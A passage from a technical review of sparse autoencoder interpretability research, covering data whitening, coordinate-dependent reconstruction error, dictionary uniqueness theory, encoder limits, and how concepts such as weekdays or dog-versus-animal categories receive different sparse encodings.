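Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whether whitening yields more interpretable latents. They trained SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 atoms. The ReLU SAEs had one of three L1 weights, and the TopK SAEs had 80 or 160 active latents. For each of the 20 settings, they trained one SAE with whitening and one without, on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

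The scores come from SAEBench, a standard set of tests. The probing score is the accuracy of a single-latent classifier across 35 yes-or-no tasks. The next score measures how well switching off 20 latents removes a spurious association, such as one between gender and profession. The last measures whether switching off the latents for one class affects only that class.

| Score (higher is better) | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
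|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions preserved | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Single-latent probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing spurious associations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeting one class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening made reconstruction slightly worse and improved probing for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. The other two scores rose only for ReLU; the small changes for TopK were not statistically significant. The 372% gain in the last row starts from a score near zero, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still score below the ordinary TopK ones.

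Another weakness of the ReLU comparison is that both autoencoders in each pair use the same penalty weight. Whitening changes the scale of the activations, so the same weight can lead to a different number of active latents. The TopK pairs have matching sparsity, so their improvement in probing is the most convincing result.

### Which loss did the whitened SAEs minimise?

Sarawatula and Klindt describe their loss in two ways that don't obviously agree. In their method section, they apply the L1 penalty in whitened space but convert the reconstruction back to the original space before computing the error. Later they explain the drop in reconstruction quality by saying that whitening gives all directions equal importance, including noisy ones, which would be true if the error were also computed in whitened space.

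The difference matters because the two versions have opposite effects on an L1 SAE. Suppose two uncorrelated concepts lie along two axes and typically have strengths of 10 and 1. Whitening brings both strengths to 1. The table shows how much squared error an SAE removes per unit of L1 penalty by representing a typical occurrence of each concept.

| Loss | Strong concept | Weak concept |
|---|---|---|
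| No whitening | 100 / 10 = 10 | 1 / 1 = 1 |
| L1 in whitened space, error in original space | 100 / 1 = 100 | 1 / 1 = 1 |
| L1 and error in whitened space | 1 / 1 = 1 | 1 / 1 = 1 |

If the error is measured in the original space, whitening makes the SAE favour strong concepts even more than usual. Strong and weak concepts get equal importance only if both terms are in whitened space. The fall in explained variance fits this second version better, because such an SAE no longer prioritises the high-variance directions. But ranking TopK latents by their whitened size could also make the reconstruction worse, so the fall isn't decisive evidence. The training code would show which version was used.

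Sarawatula and Klindt also support whitening with a simulation. They mixed two sparse sources through a random dictionary of two atoms and scored about a million candidate dictionaries for sparsity and for similarity to the true one. The sparsest candidates were the most accurate only after whitening. This makes sense when there are as many atoms as dimensions, because whitening two uncorrelated sources puts the true atoms at right angles, where an L1 penalty works well. But whitening can't put 16,384 atoms at right angles in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, so the simulation provides little evidence about SAEs of that kind.

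### One direction with most of the variance

Delisle and Tan show that a single direction can dominate the ordinary squared error. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first one. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well can get a high overall score even if it reconstructs the others poorly. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the top direction.

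They also tried whitening the activations for TopK SAEs with 64 active latents, and undid the whitening on the reconstructions before measuring the error. The table gives the unexplained share of the variance and the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The ordinary SAE's value is before each arrow, and the whitened one's is after it.

| Model | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside top direction | Prediction loss |
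|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.43% → 0.49% | 13.7% → 13.4% | 4.114 → 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91% → 0.95% | 22.1% → 21.8% | 3.196 → 3.202 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.40% → 4.91% | 19.8% → 20.0% | 3.042 → 3.041 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.040% → 0.096% | 32.3% → 19.6% | 2.505 → 2.465 |

Whitening raised the total error, the usual measure of SAE quality, in every model. For Qwen the total error more than doubled, but the error outside the top direction fell by 39% and the model's predictions improved.

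Whitening itself probably explains little of the gain in Qwen. To avoid dividing by tiny variances, Delisle and Tan added a constant to each variance, equal to one ten-thousandth of the largest. In Qwen, this constant is several hundred times larger than the average variance outside the top direction, so the map mainly shrinks the top direction and scales most of the others nearly equally. Delisle and Tan's simpler method, which removes the top direction before training and adds it back afterwards, did almost as well, with a 38% reduction at the same total number of coefficients. It also lowered the total error.

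A dominant direction could explain Sarawatula and Klindt's probing gains too, since it holds 87% of the variance at layer 8 of Pythia-160M. But when Delisle and Tan removed it, the average accuracy of classifiers using 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Delisle and Tan used different tasks and more latents per classifier than Sarawatula and Klindt, so their result is only weak evidence against this explanation.

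None of these scores shows whether an ordinary SAE and a whitened one contain the same atoms. Two dictionaries could score differently on a benchmark because of a few latents, or score alike with few atoms in common. A direct test would convert the whitened atoms back to the original coordinates and match them with the ordinary ones. It should also compare when the matched latents are active, because the correlation between two latents over the same inputs, unlike the angle between their atoms, doesn't depend on the coordinates.

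### Is there a right way to measure error?

The variance of a direction may not reflect its importance to the model. The ordinary reconstruction error gives more weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, whether or not the model uses them. Whitening gives a direction of pure noise the same weight as one that carries a concept.

RMSNorm offers some support for using ordinary length in the residual stream. It depends on the activation's length, so a stretch that favours some directions would generally change what the network computes. But this only shows that length sets the scale of the input to later layers, whose own gains and matrices can amplify one direction and discard another.

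The network's function constrains the activations even less inside an attention head. A head reads from the residual stream through a value matrix $W_V$, averages the resulting vectors over tokens, and writes back through an output matrix $W_O$. Replacing these matrices with $GW_V$ and $W_O G^{-1}$, for any invertible $G$, multiplies every value vector by $G$ but leaves the head's output unchanged. An SAE trained on the averaged value vectors could therefore find different atoms in two networks that compute the same function.

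An alternative is to measure an error by its effect on the model's output. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found that the size of a random disturbance to GPT-2's activations was only weakly correlated with the change in the model's prediction loss. Disturbances of the same size could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on their direction. The gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a very small disturbance, predicted the change better, especially in later layers.

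Counting active latents doesn't make up for this. In a proof, *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) constructs two reconstructions of the same data with equal squared error and one active latent per input. Each reconstruction preserves some linear readout (a weighted sum of the activation's entries) better than the other does.

Olmo and colleagues built the gradient into TopK's selection rule and kept the ordinary squared error. With $g$ as the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the activation, they keep the $k$ latents with the largest values of

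$$z_i + \beta\, z_i\,|d_i^\top g|$$

This happens to address TopK's problem with stretched atoms. When $h$ becomes $Ah$, the gradient becomes $(A^{-1})^\top g$, so the product $z_i\, d_i^\top g$ stays the same for every invertible $A$, even after rescaling the atoms to unit length. The larger $\beta$ is, the less the ranking depends on the coordinates. In GPT-2, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and preserved the model's predictions slightly better. Adding their atoms to the activations raised the probability of the associated tokens, on average, more than five times as much as adding TopK atoms did.

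*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) replaces the squared error with a KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. Its end-to-end SAEs feed the reconstruction through the rest of the model and minimise the divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones. This error does not depend on coordinates, because if the activations are rewritten as $Ah$ and the rest of the network is adjusted to match, the same reconstruction gives the same predictions. The SAEs still use unit-length atoms with an L1 penalty, so the penalty weights $s_i$ remain. An end-to-end SAE with an L0 penalty and adjustable thresholds would avoid both the coordinate-dependent error and these weights.

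One comparison used three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 that harmed its predictions by similar amounts. The ordinary SAE had 69 active latents per input, and the end-to-end one had 28. However, an end-to-end SAE can match the model's predictions through different computations in later layers, and this one's reconstructions led to later activations that were much further from the model's own. The third SAE was therefore end-to-end but also trained to reproduce the model's later activations, and it had 37 active latents per input.

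Braun and colleagues also matched atoms between the dictionaries, which makes this the closest available evidence on whether the choice of error changes the dictionary. End-to-end atoms were on average not very similar to their best matches in the ordinary SAE, but they also differed between end-to-end runs from different random starts, so the error measure can't explain all of the difference. The third kind of SAE gives a cleaner comparison because its atoms, like the ordinary ones, were fairly consistent across random starts. Many of its atoms closely matched ordinary ones, while a separate group pointed in very different directions. Part of this gap may come from the different numbers of active latents, but the result suggests that changing the error measure changes some atoms and leaves others much the same.

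*The Geometric Wall* (2026) proposes a measure between these two approaches. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the activation, and $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities. For a small error $\delta$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top J^\top\!\left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right) J\,\delta$$

The matrix in the middle takes the place of $A^\top A$, but it comes from the model. It also adjusts to a change of coordinates, since $J$ becomes $JA^{-1}$ when $\delta$ becomes $A\delta$. It differs from one activation to the next, so no single stretch of the data can reproduce it. The paper leaves training an SAE with this measure to future work.

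Output-based errors are also biased, because they give no weight to information that the model stores but doesn't use on the training text. An investigator may want to find that information. The choice of error therefore depends on whether an SAE should describe what the activations contain or what the model does with them.

### Layers without a common scale

Even the uniform scale, which is harmless within one layer, complicates comparisons across layers. Mazaheri (2026) shows in *Gathered, Not Admitted* that, for any positive numbers $a_\ell$, one per layer, a transformer with activations $h_\ell$ can be replaced by a network that computes the same function with activations $a_\ell h_\ell$. The normalisation before each sublayer removes the factor, so the sublayer's input is unchanged, but its output must be rescaled to match the stream.

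Mazaheri uses the argument against a diagnostic based on the average derivative of the final activation with respect to an earlier one. In Qwen3.5-9B, doubling the stream from layer 20 onwards changed no output score by more than 0.000014 but doubled the diagnostic at layer 19. The rescaled network isn't quite a standard transformer, because it also multiplies the stream itself between layers. That doesn't weaken the argument, which requires only two networks that compute the same function with different activations.

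For L1 SAEs, the same penalty weight therefore doesn't encourage sparsity equally at every layer. If layer 20 has more active latents than layer 10, the reason may only be that its activations are larger. TopK SAEs trained on single layers don't have this problem. But a crosscoder, an SAE that reconstructs several layers from one shared code, adds up the layers' squared errors, so rescaling one layer changes its weight in the total even under TopK. Dividing each layer's activations by their typical size before training removes this dependence on scale.

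The table shows how each change affects the best possible SAE, assuming unit-length atoms. Training with Adam may add other differences.

| Change | L1 SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the activations | atoms follow, codes stay the same | atoms follow, codes stay the same |
| Shift all activations | biases absorb the shift | biases absorb the shift |
| Multiply all activations by $c$ | same atoms if the penalty weight is also multiplied by $c$ | same atoms |
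| Stretch some directions more than others | new error weights and new charges, so atoms and codes can change | new error weights and a new ranking of latents, so atoms and codes can change |
| Whiten, with the whole loss in whitened space | atoms and codes can change, but earlier invertible maps no longer matter | atoms and codes can change, but earlier invertible maps no longer matter |
| Rescale each layer by its own factor | penalty weights need adjusting layer by layer; crosscoders can change | no effect on single-layer SAEs; crosscoders can change |
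| Rotate the codes instead of the activations | L1 norm generally changes | sparsity is generally lost |

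## When a sparse dictionary is unique

If the activations rotate, the best dictionary rotates with them, but there may be more than one best dictionary. Training could then return any of them, and the network would not determine which atoms it returned, even in fixed coordinates. For exact codes, mathematicians have shown that the best dictionary is unique if the data are plentiful and varied and no small group of atoms is redundant. Stretching the activations affects the three common measures of redundancy differently.

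### Spark, coherence and isometry

The *spark* of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, that is, a set in which some atom is a weighted sum of the others. The four atoms from the previous section point along the first two axes, along (1, 1, 1) and along (1, 1, −1). Any three of them are linearly independent, but all four together are dependent because (1, 1, 1) + (1, 1, −1) equals (2, 0, 0) + (0, 2, 0). The spark is therefore 4.

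A dictionary's spark determines whether its sparse codes are unique. Suppose two different codes, each with at most $k$ active latents, decode to the same activation. Their difference decodes to zero and has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so some set of $2k$ or fewer atoms is linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds $2k$, no such set exists, so the code is unique. The four atoms meet this condition for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$, and the activation (2, 2, 0) has two exact codes with two active latents each.

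Any $m + 1$ vectors in $m$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most $m + 1$, and randomly drawn atoms reach this maximum with probability one. A random dictionary for activations with 768 entries thus has a spark of 769, which is high enough for codes with up to 384 active latents to be unique. Computing the spark of a given dictionary is NP-hard, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, so researchers often rely on other measures.

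*Mutual coherence*, written $\mu$, is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. For the four atoms it is 0.58, the cosine between an axis and a slanted atom. The spark is always at least $1 + 1/\mu$, so codes are unique if $\mu(2k-1) < 1$. (Wang and colleagues print the condition as $\mu(k-1) < 1$, which is too weak: the four atoms satisfy it for $k = 2$.)

Coherence is easy to compute, but the uniqueness guarantee based on it is conservative. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.19, so the guarantee covers at most three active latents. By the Welch bound, any dictionary of that size has a coherence of at least 0.0325, so the guarantee can cover at most 15 active latents, whereas SAEs of this size often use 40.

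The *restricted isometry property* requires the decoder to roughly preserve the length of sparse codes. A dictionary has it at order $k$, with constant $\delta$, if

$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|z\|_2^2$$

for every code $z$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries. Put weights of 1 and −1 on an axis atom and a slanted one. The code's squared length is 2, but the decoded vector's is 0.85, or 0.42 times as much. With weights of 1 and 1 the ratio is 1.58. The constant at order 2 is therefore 0.58, and for pairs of atoms it always equals the coherence. If the constant at order $2k$ is below 1, no non-zero code with $2k$ entries decodes to zero, so codes with $k$ active latents are unique.

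### What survives a stretch

Spark is the same in any coordinates, because neither an invertible map nor rescaling the atoms to length 1 afterwards changes which sets of atoms are dependent. Coherence and isometry constants depend on angles and lengths, so rotations preserve them but stretches can change them. The table shows how rescaling the third coordinate affects the four atoms. Its last column gives the largest possible distance between two codes for the same activation, when each code has a single active latent and a reconstruction error of at most 0.1.

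| Third coordinate | Spark | Coherence | Largest distance between codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Doubled | 4 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Divided by ten | 4 | 0.99 | 2.01 |

These distances come from a general bound. If two codes both reconstruct an activation to within $\epsilon$, their decoded vectors are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, so the codes are at most $2\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ apart, where $\delta$ is the constant at order $2k$. In the bottom row, the two slanted atoms are almost parallel, so a strength of 1.4 on either gives nearly the same vector, and a small error can make it impossible to tell which latent was active.

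Re-encoding therefore preserves exact L0 codes, but it can break guarantees for approximate codes. It can also break guarantees that minimising the L1 norm will find the sparsest code, because these too depend on coherence or isometry. In the previous section, doubling the third coordinate changed which pair of atoms had the lowest L1 penalty for (2, 2, 0), although the spark remained 4.

### Recovering the dictionary from data

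So far the dictionary has been known, but an SAE has to learn it. When only one latent is active ($k = 1$), every activation is a multiple of one atom, so the activations lie on lines through the origin, and those lines are the atoms. With two active latents, the activations lie on planes, one for each pair of atoms that occurs. An atom is the line where two such planes cross. If two atoms only ever occur together, the data determine their plane but not the two directions within it, and any other pair of directions in that plane would fit equally well.

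The data must also include enough examples of each combination of features. Any two activations lie on some plane through the origin, so only a third activation on the same plane is evidence that a pair of features spans it.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove this for any $k$. Suppose each data point is an exact linear combination of at most $k$ atoms from a dictionary of $M$ atoms with a spark above $2k$. If the data include $k+1$ random examples for every set of $k$ atoms, then with probability one, any dictionary of $M$ atoms that reproduces the data exactly with at most $k$ active latents per data point matches the original, up to the order and scale of its atoms.

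Aharon and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2006 that needed the same number of examples. But they also assumed that the rival dictionary had a large spark and that its codes were suitably varied, which nobody can know in advance. Hillar and Sommer dropped both assumptions. They also constructed a fixed set of codes that works for every dictionary with a large enough spark, though this requires many more examples.

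This theorem marks a difference between an SAE and lasso. A regression has one coefficient vector, and for any single vector there is a rotation that makes it sparse. A dictionary has to make the codes for a whole dataset sparse at the same time, and it is much harder to find two different dictionaries that both do this. Hillar and Sommer show in a corollary that if an invertible matrix turns every code with at most $k$ non-zero entries into another such code, and $k$ is smaller than the length of the code, the matrix can only reorder and rescale the entries.

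Codes can stay the same even when a change of coordinates loses information. Dictionary learning on small patches of natural photographs typically finds atoms that are short striped patterns. When researchers first used a random matrix to compress each patch to half as many numbers, the learned atoms looked like noise because the coordinates had changed. But correlating each latent's activity with the original patches recovered the stripes, so the codes still matched.

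**Sample size.** The number of combinations limits how far the theorem applies in practice. With 16 atoms and three active latents there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 examples suffice. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active latents, the sufficient number is about $10^{98}$ examples. Fewer may be enough, and real data never contain most combinations, but the theorem does not directly apply to an SAE trained on a few hundred million activations. It also compares dictionaries of the same size with the same limit $k$, and for an SAE the researcher chooses both without knowing the right values.

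*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends uniqueness results to noisy measurements and proves that uniqueness is typical in sparse dictionary learning.

An L1 criterion can also identify a dictionary in any coordinates, if it limits the size of the latents instead of fixing the length of the atoms. *BLISS* (Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem by Hu and Huang about such a criterion, for dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions. Among all exact decompositions in which each latent's absolute values add up to at most 1 over the dataset, the criterion selects the one whose atoms span the smallest volume. If the true codes are spread widely enough, this is the true decomposition, up to order and scale. An invertible map multiplies the volume of every candidate by the same factor, so it doesn't change which one is selected.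 For exact decompositions, then, the problem with stretches comes from requiring unit-length atoms, not from the L1 norm itself. The theorem doesn't cover SAEs, because they have more atoms than dimensions and don't reconstruct exactly.

### The round-trip condition

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that TopK SAEs can meet the requirements for uniqueness. Their argument requires three properties besides sufficiently varied data. The codes must have at most $k$ active latents, which TopK enforces. The reconstruction error must be zero, which is the goal of training. And the SAE must have what they call the round-trip property, which means that decoding any code with at most $k$ active latents and then encoding the result gives the same code back.

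If decoding any sparse code and then encoding the result returns the original code, the dictionary is guaranteed to have a large enough spark. If two different sparse codes decoded to the same activation, the encoder would have to return both, but it can return only one code per activation.

A small simulation by Song and colleagues supported the prediction. They drew 16 random atoms in eight dimensions and generated 50,000 activations, each from three atoms. After matching learned atoms to true ones, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for a TopK SAE and only 0.63 for an SAE with an L1 penalty.

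Wang and colleagues ran a harder simulation, with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, five active at a time, and some atoms far more common than others. Random atoms like these have a large enough spark with high probability, but a TopK SAE's atoms had an average cosine of just 0.48 with the true ones. A variant that forces the SAE to rank its latents reached 0.81, and its reconstruction error was less than a third as large. The TopK SAE had therefore stopped well short of the best solution, which shows that training may not find the optimum even when it is unique.

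The argument's weak point for language models is its assumption of zero reconstruction error. A TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M missed about 17% of the squared length of the model's activations. With errors of that size, spark alone no longer guarantees uniqueness, and the answer depends on isometry constants, which depend on the coordinates.

Good reconstruction doesn't establish the round trip either. Training compares activations with their reconstructions, but the round trip requires re-encoding to recover every sparse code, including codes that no activation produces. An encoder that always used the two axis atoms for (2, 2, 0) would reconstruct it perfectly, even though the spark of the four atoms is too small for all codes to be unique at $k = 2$.

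### The limits of a one-step encoder

A standard SAE can't have the full round-trip property at all if it has more atoms than dimensions and $k$ is at least 2. To see why, let latent $i$ compute its value from the activation with a row of weights $w_i$, and suppose that atoms $i$ and $j$ are active with strengths $s$ and $t$. The latent computes

$$s\,(w_i \cdot d_i) + t\,(w_i \cdot d_j)$$

and must return $s$ whatever $t$ is. So $w_i \cdot d_i$ has to be 1, and $w_i \cdot d_j$ has to be 0 for every other atom. But then no atom could be a weighted sum of the others, because $w_i$ gives 1 for atom $i$ and 0 for any combination of the rest. There can't be more independent atoms than dimensions. Adding a bias doesn't help, since it contributes the same amount at every strength.

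*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves this limit for ReLU encoders. The argument above also covers TopK and JumpReLU, because neither changes the value of a latent it keeps.

The three directions at 120 degrees from the first section give an example of this failure. Projection followed by ReLU recovers a single concept exactly. But when two concepts are present with strength 1, the projections are ½, ½ and −1, so the code is ½, ½, 0. The correct code is 1, 1, 0, the only exact nonnegative code with at most two active latents. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case, but a single concept would then get twice its correct strength. Searching for the best code for each input would get both cases right.

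The limit applies to exact recovery of every sparse code. In the example, the encoder finds the right latents and gets only their strengths wrong. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs that a one-step encoder close to the true dictionary finds the active latents with high probability when the codes are random. An encoder with several steps can also avoid the limit by estimating which latents are active and then correcting for their overlap.

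To measure how much accuracy a one-step encoder loses, they simulated 16 concepts in eight dimensions with three active at a time. They trained both a one-step encoder and a small multilayer network on the true codes, and the network's output had a correlation with those codes about 0.1 higher than the encoder's. The gap was slightly wider in a larger simulation with 1,000 concepts. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, classical sparse coding, which searches for each code, beat the SAE by more than 10% on the codes and by about 10% on the atoms.

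Two SAEs with dictionaries of 16,896 atoms were then trained on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2. The SAE with a one-step encoder had a normalised error of 0.061 with 36 active latents per input. The SAE with a multilayer encoder had a lower error, 0.055, with 31 active latents. This suggests that a one-step encoder can miss sparser codes on real activations too, although the two SAEs also had different dictionaries.

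The multilayer encoder's latents were also easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict where the latent would be active. The median accuracy score was 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues take this as a reason to give up simple encoders. The result is good evidence that stronger encoders don't make latents uninterpretable, but it doesn't resolve Bricken and colleagues' worry that such encoders might recover information the network itself can't use, since a latent can be easy to describe and still play no part in the computation.

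### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that even if every training run produced the same dictionary, the codes could still differ. In two dimensions, their construction for $k = 2$ uses two atoms along the axes and two more between them, for example (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the two axis atoms, each with strength 1, or of the two slanted atoms, each with strength 0.75. Both codes are exact and equally sparse, but they share no active latents. For any encoder that uses this plane, another encoder has the same reconstruction error and activates different latents on some input.

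The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but not that SAEs learn them. The dictionary in the proof is extreme because all its atoms lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace. With 40 active latents, all 4,096 atoms would have to lie in a 40-dimensional subspace of Pythia's 768-dimensional space. Training also might not find the alternative encoder. Still, the theorem is enough to show that stable atoms don't guarantee stable codes.

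To guarantee both, Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property so that it covers only combinations that occur. Take two random inputs and combine their active latents into one set $S$. The approximate property requires the decoder to roughly preserve the length of every code that uses only latents in $S$, for all sets that arise in this way. It can be estimated on a trained SAE through the score

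$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}(\lambda_i - 1)^2 = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \neq j}(d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of dot products between the atoms in $S$. They are all 1 if the atoms are at right angles, and one of them is 0 if the atoms are dependent. For the two axis atoms and one slanted atom in the four-atom example, the eigenvalues are 1, 1.82 and 0.18, and the score is 0.44. To save computation, Nelson and colleagues take the $2k$ latents with the largest values on a single input instead of sampling pairs of inputs. They choose these because latents with large values on the same input are the most likely to overlap.

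Because the score is an average, it doesn't measure the worst case, which is what the property concerns. With 80 latents in $S$, a score of 0.11 means the squared deviations add up to about 9, and a completely dependent set needs to contribute only 1. So the score can show that a dictionary has become less redundant, but only a value below 1/80 would prove that the atoms in $S$ are independent. The score also depends on the coordinates because it is computed from dot products.

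### When two SAEs must agree

Nelson and colleagues' second theorem concerns two SAEs trained separately on the same data. Their atoms and codes must nearly match, up to order and sign, if both SAEs satisfy the approximate property with $\delta < 1$ and meet three further conditions:

- Each atom is the only one shared by some two combinations that occur, and no two atoms always occur together.
- The strengths of the latents vary freely within each combination.
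- The reconstruction error is small on every input.

The first two conditions replace the classical theorem's requirement that every combination of atoms occur, which makes this theorem far more relevant to SAEs. After publication, Nelson and colleagues checked their argument with the proof assistant Lean, found a gap, and had to tighten the condition on varied strengths. The corrected proof gives the same conclusion, and Lean has verified its central part.

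The condition on the error is severe. The theorem requires

$$\epsilon \;\le\; \frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}$$

where $\zeta$ measures how varied the strengths are. For activations of length 1, $\zeta$ can't be much larger than 1 when the atoms are nearly at right angles, and with $k = 40$ the bound is then about 0.007. A redundant dictionary makes it smaller still. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia have typical errors of about 0.4. The theorem identifies what should help, but it doesn't guarantee that any of these SAEs is unique.

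### The modified SAE

Nelson and colleagues built three variants of the TopK SAE. The first, AbsTopK, keeps the $k$ values largest in magnitude, whatever their sign. Ordinary latents can't be negative, so SAEs often learn pairs of nearly opposite atoms, whose coherence is close to 1. Signed latents make these pairs unnecessary. The second, iSAE, also adds the score $R$ to the loss as a penalty. The third, iSAE-ME, replaces the encoder with one that refines its code over five steps.

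They tested all of them on simulated activations and on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 atoms, 768 dimensions and 40 active latents in both cases. The table compares SAEs trained from different random starts. "Cosine" is the average similarity of matched atoms. "Overlap" is the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in either. The last column gives the overlap when the encoder is replaced by orthogonal matching pursuit, a search method that picks atoms one at a time for each input.

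| Data | SAE | Error | Score $R$ | Cosine | Overlap, encoder | Overlap, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Simulated | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Simulated | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Simulated | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
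| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

The simulation bears out the theory. With AbsTopK, separate runs agree closely on the atoms, yet the encoder's codes overlap by less than half. Searching with the same atoms raises the overlap to 0.91, so the one-step encoder is what holds the codes back. The five-step encoder removes the problem almost entirely. (The poor result for ordinary TopK is partly built in, because the simulated codes contain negative values that its latents can't represent.)

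The results on Pythia are more mixed, and no version improves on TopK in both error and overlap. Signed latents increase overlap the most. The penalty lowers the score to 0.114, close to the 0.103 expected of random directions. It also makes the search more consistent, but the encoder's own codes are less consistent than with AbsTopK. The five-step encoder reconstructs best but has the lowest cosine and overlap of the four, although its codes differ less in numerical size than those of ordinary TopK. On DINOv2, an image model, the penalty did raise the encoder's overlap, from 0.52 to 0.59. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, which would explain why a more capable encoder doesn't help on real activations.

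On Pythia, searching for the sparsest codes is less consistent than using a one-step encoder for every version. If the learned atoms determined those codes well, the search should be at least as consistent as the encoder, as it is in the simulation. Matching pursuit is greedy and can itself miss the best code, but the pattern suggests that many activations have several codes of nearly equal quality. Encoders may then agree partly because they are simple, which leads separate runs to similar codes.

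## Several sparse encodings of the same concept

A concept often has more than one sparse encoding, even with exact reconstruction and fixed coordinates. In a regression, the analyst picks one by choosing a baseline category, whereas an SAE learns one during training, and which one it learns depends on the sparsity penalty, the dictionary size and how often concepts occur together.

### Seven weekdays

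Suppose every activation represents one day of the week. All seven days are equally common, and their directions are orthogonal unit vectors. The obvious dictionary has one atom per day and uses one latent per input. Another dictionary uses Monday's vector as the decoder bias, which is added to every reconstruction. Monday then needs no active latents, and each other day needs one, whose atom points from Monday to that day. The average number of active latents per input drops from 1 to 6/7.

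The L0 penalty is therefore lower with a baseline day, but any other day would serve as well as Monday. The L1 penalty is instead lower when the bias is the average of the seven directions. Every other day is √2 away from Monday, so with unit-length atoms each of the six latents adds about 1.41 to the penalty when it is active. The average is only 0.93 away from each day.

| Decoder bias | Atoms | Average L0 | Average L1 | Cosine between atoms |
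|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | seven, one per day | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Monday | six, from Monday to each other day | 0.86 | 1.21 | 0.5 |
| Average of the seven days | seven, from the average to each day | 1 | 0.93 | −0.17 |

A TopK SAE with k = 1 has zero loss for all three encodings and for infinitely many others, because seven atoms and one active latent are enough to reach it with any bias. The L1 solution is the least arbitrary because it treats all the days alike, just as Ollier and Viallon's method treats the strata in a regression alike.

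In ordinary text, most tokens have nothing to do with weekdays. A bias equal to Monday would be wrong for all of them, and the SAE would need another latent to cancel it. "No weekday" acts as an eighth category, and an L0 penalty makes the most common category the baseline. With all seven weekdays equally common, Monday could become the baseline only if more than seven eighths of the inputs mentioned a weekday. An arbitrary baseline is therefore mainly a risk for SAEs trained on narrow datasets, in which every input belongs to one of a few categories.

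*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* gives a more general result for L1 penalties, which also suggests that exclusive categories are fairly safe. If each category is absent from at least half the inputs, a dictionary with one atom per category passes the paper's test for a local optimum, regardless of the angles between the atoms.

### Dogs and other animals

The problem is worse when one category implies another. Let $a$ be a direction for "animal" and $d$ a direction for what is specific to dogs, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation is $a + d$ for a dog and $a$ for any other animal. With one atom for each direction, a dog activates two latents. If a merged atom $a + d$ replaces $d$, a dog activates only one. The "animal" latent must then be zero on dogs, because otherwise the reconstruction would include $a$ twice. Both dictionaries have two atoms and reconstruct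 every activation exactly, but the merged one encodes dogs more sparsely.

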